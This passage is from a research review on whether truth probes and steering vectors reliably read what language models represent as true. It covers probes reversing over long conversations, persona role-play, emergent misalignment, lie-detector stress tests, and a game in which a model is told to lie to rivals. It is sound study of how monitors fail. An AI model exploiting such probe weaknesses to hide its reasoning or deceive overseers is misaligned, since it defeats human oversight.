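
### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Geiger was a lead developer of DAS, and Makelov and colleagues thank him for helping to write parts of their paper. Wu and colleagues argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later weights ignore, so a genuine representation may lie partly along those directions. If so, losing the effect when that part is left out would not prove that the representation is an illusion.

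Their example is a network that Makelov and colleagues had used. It turns an input *x* into three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which equals *x*. Makelov and colleagues treat the third value, direction (0, 0, 1), as the genuine route. Removing the part of this direction that has no effect on the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 should make the output 5. Patching along the original direction does this, but patching along the shortened one gives only 1.8, so the route fails the test, although both sides consider it genuine.

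This number depends on whether the vector is rescaled. The patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and if (0, 0.4, 0.2) is rescaled to that length, the output is 5 again. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but recalculating the patch directly shows otherwise. However, the direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory in this network also passes the rescaled test, so the example still shows that the test can fail to tell the two apart, at least in a network this small.

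The two groups also disagree about the size of the effect in GPT-2. The perceptron patch made the model give the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which Wu and colleagues take as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share the task, so it matters if patching just one removes nearly half of the model's preference for the right name. Wu and colleagues answer that such percentages can mislead, because a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 roughly halves the preference without changing the model's answer. When they repeated the search, they got similar results, with about 4% of predictions changing as intended when they patched the perceptron and 70% when they patched the residual stream.

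So the dispute is mostly about interpretation. Wu and colleagues would regard a confirmed case as interesting hidden structure in the network. But to show that a conversation changes a model's behaviour through some representation, a patch has to act through a route that the model uses during conversations. A patch that works only by setting *x₂* to a value it never normally takes can't show this.

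### How often do interventions take the wrong route?

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models of up to 7 billion parameters, because nobody knows all the pathways in a real model. The test prompts alone never activated the added pathways, and switching them off showed which interventions depended on them.

DAS readily found these pathways. When the pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, 81–100% of DAS's successes on a task of choosing "he" or "she" relied mainly on them. On subject–verb agreement, the share ranged from under 1% to 76%, depending on the model and the type of pathway.

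Liu and Chen found that discarding patched activations that are far from normal ones does not work as a safeguard. On the pronoun task, successes through a planted pathway were usually closer to normal activations than genuine successes were, and two standard distance measures did worse than chance at detecting them (AUROC 0.21–0.46). Liu and Chen got better results from later layers, where they restricted each neuron to its range in normal runs with the same answer and measured how much of the model's decision disappeared. This detected pathways that pushed neurons out of range (AUROC 0.82–1.00), but was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal.

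In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range, and at most 0.2% did for patching along a difference of means. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the direction it had originally found and the main directions of variation, up to about 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement looked suspicious. These figures are reassuring about simple directions, but the check detected at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which each neuron stayed within its normal range, so it would probably miss similar cases in real models.

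### How reliable is steering as evidence?

Some directions steer a model more consistently than others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) links this to the pairs of contrasting examples used to compute the vector. Each pair gives a difference between two activations. Steering was reliable when these differences pointed in similar directions and the two groups of activations were well separated. Otherwise, the behaviour was probably too complex for one direction to describe.

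Steering with an averaged vector can fail when a concept's direction depends on context. If truth shifts activations by (2, 0) in one conversation and by (−2, 0) in another, the average is (0, 0), and adding it has no effect. If the shifts are (2, 0) and (0, 2), the average is (1, 1), which is 45 degrees away from both. Poor results with an averaged vector could therefore mean that the model uses a different direction in each context, rather than that it doesn't use the concept.

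Successful steering is ambiguous too, because it can't establish that a vector is the direction along which the model represents the concept. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that different vectors can have exactly the same effect on the output, at least when one approximates the later layers as linear. In the two-entry example, where only *x₂* affects the output, adding (0, 1) has the same effect as adding (5, 1), but the two vectors would give very different scores as probes.

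Producing a behaviour by adding a vector does not show that the model normally produces it in the same way. Researchers can extract a vector from a prompt with worked examples of a task and add it to a run without the examples, and the model will often do the task. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) points out that this leaves open whether the vector captures everything the model does when it reads the examples. Joshi and colleagues describe a steering vector as a "control handle". They would want to see the vector work on new kinds of input, and affect the intended concept specifically, before saying that the model represents the concept there.

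Lampinen and colleagues found that steering along one direction can have very different effects at different points in a conversation. Researchers therefore need to repeat a steering test in every context they want to draw conclusions about, including new conversations.

### When does a representation count as a belief?

Even a representation that affects behaviour may not deserve to be called a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

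- **Accuracy:** the representation should usually be right about things the model can be expected to know.
- **Coherence:** it should respect logic, so that a statement and its negation don't both count as true, and rewording a claim shouldn't change its status.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading truth from the activations should work across subjects.
- **Use:** the model should rely on the representation in deciding what to output.

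None of these is enough by itself. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that were more than 80% accurate on simple facts. When they added negated statements, accuracy fell to 40–60%, so the probes had been tracking something other than truth.

Context dependence most directly threatens uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein say that a model that stored truth along one axis but reversed it for some subjects would be encoding truth in different ways. The selective switch that Lampinen and colleagues found looks like this. But the model might instead have started to represent false claims about the topic of conversation as true, which would be a problem of accuracy. Steering could help decide between these explanations by showing whether pushing the representation of a statement about the topic towards the original "true" end of the axis still makes the model act as if the statement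 were true.

Accuracy is hard to judge on some of these topics. Herrmann and Levinstein want to measure it only on settled questions, and give "humans have free will" as an example of a claim that is too disputed. Whether a language model is conscious is surely also disputed, so switched answers about consciousness are weak evidence of inaccuracy.

A direction can remain coherent when a conversation moves "I have feelings" to the true side, provided that "I do not have feelings" moves to the false side. It is no longer coherent if both end up on the true side. The direction may fail the use criterion if a model relies on it in a short exchange but not after a long one.

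A representation that changes during a conversation could still count as a belief, since people also revise their beliefs when they learn something new. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs should be within a conversation. They also let the standard for uniformity depend on the available methods. If researchers could predict how a conversation would rotate the truth direction, they could adjust their probe to match, and a representation that changes with context might still meet the standard.

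## Does what a model represents as true change over a conversation?

Some change is reasonable. A person who reads that December falls in winter in New York has a reason to believe that the city's shortest days come in December, and a model that uses its context should also move the second statement towards "true". A measure of what the model represents as true is suspect if it changes in response to text that has no bearing on the statement, or if a conversation reverses it without offering evidence.

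### How truth probes respond to premises

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025) studied this with only one or a few sentences of context. The first version appeared in 2024, before the work on long conversations. They gave Llama 2 and OLMo, two families of open-weight models, school science questions such as whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. In the prompt, they followed the question with a premise labelled correct or incorrect, such as "December is during the winter for New York", and then with one of the answers, also labelled correct or incorrect.

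The researchers trained truth probes on the activation at the last full stop, some on prompts without premises and others on prompts with affirmed premises. For Llama 2 7B, the table shows the average probability that the logistic regression probes assigned to an answer being true.

| Premise before the answer | Probe trained without premises | Probe trained with premises |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting, called correct | 0.78 | 0.92 |
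| Supporting, called incorrect | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Contradicting, called incorrect | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Contradicting, called correct | 0.24 | 0.10 |

Even the probe trained without premises responded strongly to them. In Llama 2 7B, Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe was unaffected by the premises and still classified answers better than chance. So these probes don't show what the model would represent as true without the context.

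Results for denied premises are harder to judge, because there are two sensible ways to treat such premises. If the model treats the prompt as reliable, a supporting premise labelled incorrect should not make an answer more likely. If the model relies on what it learned in training, the label should make no difference. The scores of 0.59 and 0.60 fall between these two patterns.

A second dataset removes most of this ambiguity, because it describes pictures that the model isn't shown. One description is "Four children are playing in some water", and the hypothesis is "The children are wet". The description is the model's only information about the picture, so calling it incorrect should remove its support for the hypothesis. But the logistic regression probe trained with premises gave such hypotheses an average probability of 0.81 when the description was called incorrect, not far below the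 0.90 when it was called correct.

Irrelevant text also moved the scores. Schouten and colleagues replaced the letters of each premise with random ones and divided the resulting change in probability by the change the real premise caused. For example, if the real premise raises a probability from 0.50 to 0.70 and the random letters raise it to 0.60, the ratio is 0.5. On the science questions, the average ratio was 1.04 for the logistic regression probe trained without premises and 0.52 for the one trained with them.

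The improvement suggests that part of the problem came from training the probe without premises. Still, random letters had about half the effect of a relevant sentence, when they should have had almost none. The problem also persisted in a larger model, Llama 2 13B, where the ratio for the probe trained without premises was 1.80. Sturgeon and colleagues cite this work when they caution that their own truth probes may track coherence or likelihood rather than belief.

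Schouten and colleagues also tested whether the truth direction affects the model's inference. In layers 8 to 14 of Llama 2 13B, they shifted the activations at the end of each affirmed premise towards the "false" side, by the distance between the average true and average false activations. They then measured the answer's position along the same direction. Answers that the premise supported became less probable and answers that it contradicted became more probable, as expected if the model now treated the premise as false. The largest average change was about ten percentage points.

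This is causal evidence, but the measured outcome is a probe score. Moving one statement along the direction affects where a later statement falls along it, but the experiment doesn't show that either position affects the model's answers.

### Does context change the direction itself?

In these experiments, the researchers held the direction fixed and measured how statements moved along it. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) tested whether the direction itself changes. They told four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters to support or refute a statement, with and without a relevant passage. For each statement, they took the activation just before the true reply and subtracted the activation just before the false one. They compared this difference with and without the passage.

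In all four models, the two differences were nearly perpendicular in the early layers. The angle between them shrank in the middle layers, then either held steady or grew again in the later layers. Passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training changed the direction of the difference more than passages that agreed with it. Adding a passage also tended to increase the distance between the activations for true and false replies, most consistently in Llama-3.1-8B.

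However, these measurements may have little to do with truth. For any one statement, the true and false replies are the supporting and refuting replies, and which is which depends on the label. Swapping the labels would reverse both differences without changing their lengths or the angle between them. The method therefore can't distinguish a change in how the model represents truth from a change in how it prepares to agree or disagree. Adarsh and colleagues found no consistent link between their measurements and changes in the probabilities of the words "True" and "False", and they ran no interventions.

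### Opposite day

A conversation can also reverse a model's answers without giving it any information about the subject. Lampinen and colleagues started with a very simple case, an "opposite day" instruction given to Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt had three exchanges with scripted replies. The first was the instruction and an acknowledgement, and the other two were questions with wrong answers, one of which was that the Earth is about a million times larger than the Sun.

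On held-out science questions, the original factuality direction reversed in two steps. After the instruction, the gap between right and wrong answers became much smaller. After the worked examples, wrong answers lay further towards the "factual" end than right ones. A direction fitted to ethics questions also reversed. The model's accuracy on general factual questions fell too, from 99.0% to 11.8%.

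Lampinen and colleagues then added opposite-day questions to the training set, because developers train models to answer truthfully, so the true answer is usually also the expected one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that if the two coincide throughout the training data, a probe for the true answer and a probe for the expected answer are the same probe.

Later work supports this kind of training data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on elementary facts and on answers that conflicted with the model's instructions. Overall, the probe separated true from false statements better than eight earlier probes, including when the prompt told the model to play characters such as a flat-earther.

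The new direction that Lampinen and colleagues fitted still scores right answers above wrong ones on opposite day because they trained it to. This makes it a stricter test for other conversations. If it reverses in those conversations too, the reason can't simply be that it follows whichever answer an opposite-day instruction calls for. It could still follow the expected answer in some other way, since one unusual prompt in the training data can't rule out every feature that normally goes with truth.

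### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

Lampinen and colleagues next replayed two longer conversations to Gemma. One was part of a published exchange in which a user and a different model discussed whether that model was conscious. The researchers changed the model's name to Gemma. In the other, the model began by describing the spiritual power of chakras, which some traditions hold to be centres of energy in the body, and ended by calling itself a god.

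At each turn, they scored two sets of yes/no questions. One set was generic and covered basic science, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and the model's identity, such as whether it is a large language model. The other set was about the topic of the conversation and included questions such as "Do you experience qualia?", meaning subjective experiences.

Scores for the generic questions stayed roughly the same through both conversations. For the topic questions, the margin between right and wrong answers became negative in both, so on balance the wrong answers lay closer to the factual end. The original direction, without opposite-day training, gave similar results. The pattern also held in most layers from the point where the right answers to generic questions became reliably decodable, at about layers 24 to 26.

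The chakras conversation is the better evidence about factuality, and the researchers included it partly because its answers should be less ambiguous. Both conversations gave the same result, which makes it less likely that disputed labels are the whole explanation.

Conversation length could also explain the reversal. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) reports that truth directions transfer well between short conversations that end on a lie, but poorly to longer ones in which the lie comes earlier. If length alone had made Lampinen and colleagues' probe unreliable, its scores for generic questions should have worsened too. They mostly didn't, so the reversal depends on what the conversation was about.

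### What produces the reversal?

Gemma hadn't written its side of either conversation, so the researchers reran the one about consciousness with Gemma writing its own replies. They changed the user's messages only slightly, to fit those replies. The topic questions reversed in much the same way, so the effect doesn't depend on using replies written by another model.

The change can also happen quickly. In another script, two language models argued about whether they were conscious, one for and one against. After a few turns, the topic scores swung back and forth depending on which part Gemma was playing. If each message simply added evidence, we would expect the scores to drift more slowly. Lampinen and colleagues interpret the swings as role-play rather than a change in the model's underlying knowledge.

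Stories changed the scores much less than the conversations had. The researchers had a user ask for a science-fiction story and then supplied one as the model's reply. A story about a civilisation inside the Sun hardly changed the scores for questions about its content. A story about a language model that became conscious and shared the tested model's name had a somewhat larger effect.

The stories and conversations differed in more than whether the claims came from the model's own character. Each story came in a single reply, while the conversations developed over several exchanges, and the researchers used only two stories. The results therefore don't establish that a claim has to come from the model's own character to affect what the model represents as true. A fairer comparison would put the same claims in both formats, at similar length.

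Lampinen and colleagues partly undid the effect by changing the tone at the end of the chakras conversation. They added a message telling the model that it had been under evaluation and asking it to report any problems with its replies. In the scripted response, the model criticised what it had said. The topic scores moved a long way back towards the right answers, but not far enough to restore the original order.

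Unexpectedly, the added exchange also considerably reduced the probe's margin on generic questions, although accuracy barely changed and the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly. The researchers suggest, but haven't tested, that playing a critic of its own answers might make the model less confident in later ones.

### Other models and another way to find the direction

The effect was weaker in smaller versions of Gemma 3. The topic questions reversed in the 12-billion-parameter version, though less strongly than in the 27-billion one, and the 4-billion version showed little reliable change. The smallest model is also worse at using a long context, so size itself may not be the cause.

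The main finding about long conversations rests on the Gemma family, and evidence from other model families is limited. In Qwen3 14B, the directions for factuality and ethics both reversed on opposite day, though the results were noisier. But Qwen answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly in an empty context, where guessing would give 50%. Without a reliable starting point, Lampinen and colleagues couldn't test whether a conversation would reverse its representations.

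Most of the retained directions from contrast-consistent search (CCS) classified the topic questions better than chance in an empty context. After the conversations, they usually did no better than chance, and often did worse. This resembles the main result but adds little support for it, because many of those directions also failed on generic questions.

### Do the model's answers change too?

The table shows how often Gemma 3 27B answered each set of questions correctly.

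| Questions | No context | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

Gemma's answers broadly matched the probe results. After either conversation, Gemma answered general questions almost as well as before but did much worse on the topic it had been discussing. The match was closest for chakras. A model that had become confused or said "yes" to everything would get about half of a balanced set right, whereas a score of 0% means that Gemma answered every question wrong, including saying "no" where the answer was yes.

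The result for consciousness is less clear. The percentages would fit a set of 22 questions, with 19 answered correctly before the conversation and 8 after. If the set is that small, random guessing would produce 8 or fewer correct answers about 14% of the time. Gemma's accuracy certainly fell, but it isn't clear that the negative margin reflects systematically reversed answers.

The identity questions complicate the claim that generic information is preserved. Gemma's accuracy on them fell from 90.0% to 63.3% after the chakras conversation, in which the model had called itself a god. The drop makes sense because that claim bears on what the model is. Whether a question counts as generic or topic-related therefore depends on the conversation, and science questions make a cleaner control.

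Opposite day is different because the model's answers reversed while the direction trained on opposite-day examples was meant to stay the same. In the longer conversations, that direction reversed along with the answers. So the direction doesn't simply track what the model is about to say, but it isn't a stable record of the facts that could be used to check the model's answers either.

All these comparisons are between averages. For chakras, every answer was wrong after the conversation, so a probe had no correct answers to identify. The consciousness questions would allow a better test, since Gemma still answered some correctly and one could check whether the probe ranked the right answer higher on those. Lampinen and colleagues report the overall margin and accuracy, which don't show whether it did.

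Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asked models factual questions and trained a probe on their first answers to separate right from wrong. He then froze the probe and tracked both its output and the models' answers through short exchanges in which the user asked again, agreed, or challenged the answer, sometimes with a correct or incorrect alternative. Asking again almost never corrected a mistake, but supplying the right answer often did.

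In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score rose when a wrong answer became correct and fell when a correct answer became wrong, as a measure of truth should. But it also rose when the model repeated a wrong answer. In one set of 81 cases, covering 80 questions, the model was still wrong after the user asked again. The score rose on 79 of those questions. Tran concludes that the score correlates with the persistence of an answer rather than its truth, but "persistence" doesn't describe it well, because the score also rises when the model corrects itself.

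If this happened generally, a probe could score a false claim as more true merely because the model had repeated it. That would matter for long conversations, which repeat their central claims. But Tran found partial support in only one other model, Llama-3-8B, and in four more the pattern didn't hold for questions outside the probe's training set. His probe also averaged over free-text answers, whereas Lampinen and colleagues scored both "Yes" and "No" to the same question. Repetition may explain the reversals in their conversations, but this still needs to be checked.

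### Steering before the answer

In their steering test, Lampinen and colleagues added a direction that separates yes-questions from no-questions to Gemma's activations while the model answered the topic questions. They had fitted this direction at the token before the answer, using generic questions from the empty and opposite-day contexts.

Steering made the model more likely to say "Yes", as intended, both in an empty context and after the consciousness conversation. After the chakras conversation, the same intervention made the model more likely to say "No".

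| Questions | Steering with no context | Steering after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Towards "Yes" | Towards "Yes" |
| Chakras | Towards "Yes" | Towards "No" |

So a steering vector that works as intended in one long conversation may do the opposite in another.

The two conversations had similar effects on the answer-token scores but different effects on steering, so a reversed score at the answer is not enough to predict that steering before the answer will reverse. The chakras result has at least two possible explanations. The axis for yes and no at the earlier token may have turned during the conversation, so that the old vector now points partly towards "No". Or the axis may not have moved, and later layers may respond to the vector differently. Refitting the probe at that token would help distinguish these explanations by showing whether the axis had moved.

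The experiment also measures something narrower than its label, "behavioral factuality", might suggest. Half the questions in each set have "Yes" as the correct answer and half have "No", so a push towards "Yes" raises accuracy on the first half and lowers it on the second. A change in the balance of yes and no answers shows that the intervention affects the reply, but not that it makes the model more or less truthful. The appendix describes no comparison with random vectors.

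Lampinen and colleagues say that steering at the earlier token doesn't test the cause of their main result, which remains a correlation with behaviour. They add that asking a test question might alter the model's state, for instance by prompting it to change roles. They studied only a few conversations, because each needed its own set of questions, and they haven't identified the mechanism that changes answers about the conversation's topic while leaving most others unchanged.

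## Does a model playing a character represent the character's beliefs as true?

Lampinen and colleagues explained their reversals as role-play. If they are right, asking a model to play a character should also change which statements it represents as true. *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested this with historical figures and found much smaller changes than those reversals. A model playing Charles Darwin will assert Victorian beliefs that scientists have since abandoned, but a truth probe still scores them as false.

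### Two sets of falsehoods

A persona prompt can shift a probe's scores for all statements, regardless of what the character would believe. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore compared two sets of statements, all false by modern standards. One set contains falsehoods that the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin. The other contains falsehoods on similar topics that the character would have rejected, such as invented events or, for Darwin, misconceptions scientists had already discarded by 1882. If the probe only responds to the presence of a persona, the scores for both sets should shift together. If the model takes on Darwin's beliefs, the scores for the first set should move towards "true" relative to the second.

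A language model wrote 120 statements of each kind for each of 15 personas. Ten were real people, from Herodotus and Thucydides to Alan Turing and Richard Nixon. The other five were types, such as an Athenian chronicler and a Victorian spiritualist, which avoid the problem that a famous person may have disagreed with his contemporaries.

The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers' lightest method of inducing a persona was a system prompt telling the model who it was. In another method, they left out the name and gave the model up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, written in the first person. For persona fine-tuning, they trained the model on 300 replies in the character's voice. They also tried character training, a more thorough procedure from Maiya and colleagues that shapes a persona using a written set of principles.

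When asked for details such as its name and birthplace, the model with the system prompt answered in character every time, and the fine-tuned model did so 98% of the time. The model given 32 biographical facts did so only 50% of the time, because it usually recognised famous people but not obscure ones. So at least for prompting and fine-tuning, a failure to adopt the persona can't explain a small change in the probe's scores.

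### The protection gap

The probe was a logistic regression trained on 1,600 true and false statements without any persona. Sturgeon and colleagues' main measure, the protection gap, is the change in the average score of falsehoods the character believes minus the change for falsehoods it rejects. The table gives both changes at layer 30, in the probe's raw units, and the changes for two sets of true statements.

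| Method | Believed falsehoods | Rejected falsehoods | Protection gap | Truths known in the era | Simple truths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | −0.91 | −1.88 | 0.97 | −1.61 | −2.38 |
| 32 biographical facts | −0.50 | −1.38 | 0.88 | −1.84 | −3.26 |
| Persona fine-tuning | −0.07 | −1.67 | 1.60 | −1.00 | −2.55 |

The gap was positive for all 15 personas under each method. But the believed falsehoods didn't rise. Everything fell, and they fell least.

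Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that the model still represents the believed falsehoods as false. After fine-tuning, these statements scored −1.44 on average, while a simple truth such as "the Sun is larger than the Moon" scores around +2.0 in the model without a persona. However, fine-tuning lowered the scores of simple truths by 2.55 on average, and a drop of that size would take a score of +2.0 below zero. The sign of the score is therefore a poor guide to truth once the persona is in place. Comparing the believed falsehoods with truths known in the era is more informative. Fine-tuning lowered the scores of those truths by 1.00 and narrowed the gap between the two groups by 0.93.

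It is also unclear how much of the gap depends on the particular person. When the researchers replaced the biographical facts with neutral ones, such as facts about Antarctica, the gap in Llama was 0.33. With facts from other personas' lives it was 0.67, about three quarters of the 0.88 that the right biography produced. Most of those other lives were also set in the distant past, so Llama may largely have been responding to the general historical period. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, only the right biography produced a positive gap.

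If the model had adopted the character's whole worldview, truths he would have rejected should have fallen further than truths he accepted. Sturgeon and colleagues found no significant difference, but they had not matched the two sets of truths by topic, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison between falsehoods.

The model seems to encode which claims a character would accept. A separate probe distinguished falsehoods the character believes from those it rejects with 95.2% accuracy. This probe's direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003), which makes it less likely that the truth probe was just detecting what the character would say.

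### Comparison with emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Sturgeon and colleagues used it as an example of what a deeper change might look like. They trained Llama on harmful advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers to open-ended questions from 0% to 6%. They then scored false statements in 13 categories, from Holocaust denial to simple geography errors.

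Raw probe scores aren't comparable between models, because training can stretch or shift the scale. The researchers therefore calibrated the scores within each model:

*calibrated score = (score − average for false statements) / (average for true statements − average for false statements)*.

A typical false statement now scores 0 and a typical true one scores 1. For example, if false statements average −4 and true ones average 1, a statement at −3 has a calibrated score of 0.2. The protection gaps in the table above are in raw units, so a gap of 0.88 there can't be compared directly with a shift of 0.28 on this scale.

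The researchers also tested whether each model defended a prefilled false claim when challenged and whether it relied on the claim to answer a downstream question. These are the main results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training | Shift towards "true" (0–1 scale) | Claims defended |
|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% |
| Character training | 0.124 | 62.3% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% |

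Sturgeon and colleagues describe role-play and emergent misalignment as points on a spectrum of how deeply a model internalises a belief. The top and bottom rows fit this description, and so do the downstream questions, where the persona models reasoned consistently with their false claims 36% of the time and the misaligned model did so 82% of the time. Character training does not fit, because it led to slightly more defence than emergent misalignment did but less than half the shift on the probe.

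The figures in the middle column measure different things, though. The 0.124 for character training is the gap between believed and rejected falsehoods at layer 30. At layer 56 it is 0.201. The 0.28 for emergent misalignment is the average rise at layer 56 in just the two categories with the largest rises, denial of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible for them. The 56% defence rate covers all 13 categories, where the average rise was only about 0.11. If that average replaces the 0.28, character training and emergent misalignment look similar on both measures.

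The result for character training also depends heavily on the probe. The gap of 0.201 comes from a probe refitted to the trained model. With the original model's probe and calibration, the gap was 0.04. Keeping that probe's direction but recalculating the averages for true and false statements gave a gap of 0.39. The effect has the same sign in all three cases, but its size is uncertain.

The evidence for the shift under emergent misalignment is stronger. Training rotated Llama's truth direction considerably, to a cosine of 0.58 with the original, so the researchers fitted a new probe to the misaligned model. That probe may have been measuring something new. But when they scored the same model with the original probe and calibration, the rise for historical denial was 0.48, compared with 0.29 under the new probe.

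Another possible explanation for the difference is that the misaligned model received more training. To check this, the researchers trained a model to play Ada Lovelace with the same settings and number of examples (7,049) as a misaligned model. The Lovelace model defended 3.3% of its claims, and the misaligned model defended 45.8%. The amount of training therefore doesn't explain the difference, at least for this character.

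### Does the probe score predict which claims a model defends?

Sturgeon and colleagues compared the probe score of each falsehood a persona believed with whether the persona defended it when challenged. For 1,800 statements across the 15 fine-tuned personas, the correlation was 0.21. Personas were somewhat more likely to defend claims with higher scores, but the score accounted for only about 4% of the variation in whether they did.

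Even this weak link could come from plausibility, since a plausible falsehood may both score higher and be easier to defend. To reduce that problem, the researchers used the change in each statement's score during training instead of the score itself, and the correlation fell to 0.15. In the misaligned model, they found no link within categories (−0.05).

In other cases, the probe scores clearly don't match behaviour. The misaligned model often defended errors such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany", although the scores for that category had risen by only 0.01. For the Lovelace model, scores for falsehoods that Lovelace believed rose by 0.17, yet the model almost always gave up those claims when challenged.

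The defence test may be partly responsible. The researchers prefilled the claims, so the test measures whether a model defends a claim already in its own turn, and emergent misalignment seems to make models more likely to do this for falsehoods in general. The misaligned Llama did not defend all prefilled claims equally: it defended 55% of misaligned falsehoods but only 35% of true statements. Still, a high defence rate is not enough to show that a model represents a claim as true.

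Later work also suggests that misaligned models may not have fully internalised the falsehoods they were trained on. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.6-27B, each on one harmless false fact. All the copies stated their false fact, but the most misaligned were those in which a truth probe still scored the true version well above the false one (a correlation of 0.96 across the facts, excluding one outlier). When the training data instead described a coherent world in which the false fact was true, the model represented it as true more fully, and was less misaligned for 11 of the 12 facts.

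The two papers can both be right, because they measured different claims. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues probed the same fact the model had been trained on. Sturgeon and colleagues trained on medical advice but probed only claims about other subjects. A model could continue to represent the advice as false while its scores for historical denial rose. So the rise doesn't show that the model became misaligned because it believed the training data.

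Emergent misalignment may also be a less stable point of comparison than it appears. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data, and that the model's representations drifted back and forth during training regardless of whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The comparison would be stronger if the probe results held across several versions of the harmful data. Some evidence suggests they do, since a Qwen model trained on insecure code also showed a rise for historical denial, though a smaller one.

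### Why did conversations produce reversals when personas didn't?

The persona experiments and the conversation experiments differ in several ways. The lie-detector tests by von Klinski and colleagues help separate these differences because they combine a short persona prompt with answers in the model's own turn.

| | Historical personas | Lie-detector tests | Long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
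| Main models | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 27B |
| Context | Persona prompt, biography or fine-tuning | Persona prompt | Several exchanges on one topic |
| Position of the claim | User's turn | Model's turn | Model's turn |
| Probe's training data | Statements in plain text | Facts in chat format, with some answers that conflict with instructions | Yes/no answers in chat format, with opposite-day examples |
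| Result | Small shift towards "true" | True answers still score higher | Wrong answers score higher on the topic |

Whether a claim appears in the user's turn or the model's could matter a great deal. The model can process a statement in the user's turn as something another speaker said, without committing its character to it. Sturgeon and colleagues say that scoring the statements in the model's turn changes little, but the appendix they refer to doesn't report that test. In the lie-detector experiments, the answers were in the model's turn, and the probe that von Klinski and colleagues designed had an AUROC of at least 0.9 in all three models, including Gemma 3 27B, the model in which conversations produced reversals. Putting the claim in the model's turn is therefore not enough to cause a reversal when the context is only a persona prompt.

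The persona effects may have been small partly because of the text format used to train the probe. On Llama 3.3 70B, von Klinski and colleagues compared two probes trained on the same facts, one in plain text and the other in chat format. When true and false answers followed the same persona prompt, the plain-text probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.607 and the chat-format probe with an AUROC of 0.885. The probe in the persona experiments was also trained on plain text, so it may have missed part of any change. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch. They checked Darwin with a probe trained in the fine-tuned model's own format and found a similar protection gap.

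Lampinen and colleagues found the reversals with and without opposite-day training, so that training doesn't explain them. But the probe could still be tracking the answer that the context calls for, the ambiguity that *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes. Such a probe could reverse on a "Yes" in the model's turn when the conversation calls for a different answer. It would have less to track in a statement in the user's turn, which isn't an answer to anything.

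Another difference is that the margin in the conversations compared the right and wrong answers to the same question, whereas the persona experiments compared two sets of false statements. The persona experiments did not check whether "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" scored as more true than its negation, so they could have missed a reversal of that kind.

The remaining difference is the long exchange itself, which is probably the most important, though none of these experiments isolates it. Length alone seems an unlikely cause, because the 32 biographical answers also make a long context in the model's own voice. Those answers cover things like birthplace and education and don't argue for the character's theories, whereas the model's turns in the conversations about consciousness and chakras repeatedly contained claims about the topic of the test questions. One could test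 whether this matters by having a model play Darwin through several exchanges in which he defends the aether, then scoring both "Yes" and "No" in the model's turn when the user asks whether light needs a medium. A second version, with the same number of exchanges about Darwin's childhood, would show whether the model has to argue for a claim before its representation reverses.

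## Does a reversed truth probe show a change in the model or a fault in the probe?

When a truth probe ranks false answers above true ones in a new context, the model may have started to represent the false answers as true. Alternatively, the probe may always have measured some other property that correlated with truth in the training examples. Either would produce an AUROC below 0.5, so we can't tell from the score which explanation is correct.

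### A game with two labels

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Dylan Jayabahu studies this problem with a small game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user claims to be either an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. In the main version, it replies with a letter that stands for 0 or 1. The prompt changes this code on every trial, so a probe can't find the answer by learning that "K" means 1.

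Each trial has a true bit and a prescribed answer, which is the value that the rules call for.

| User | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
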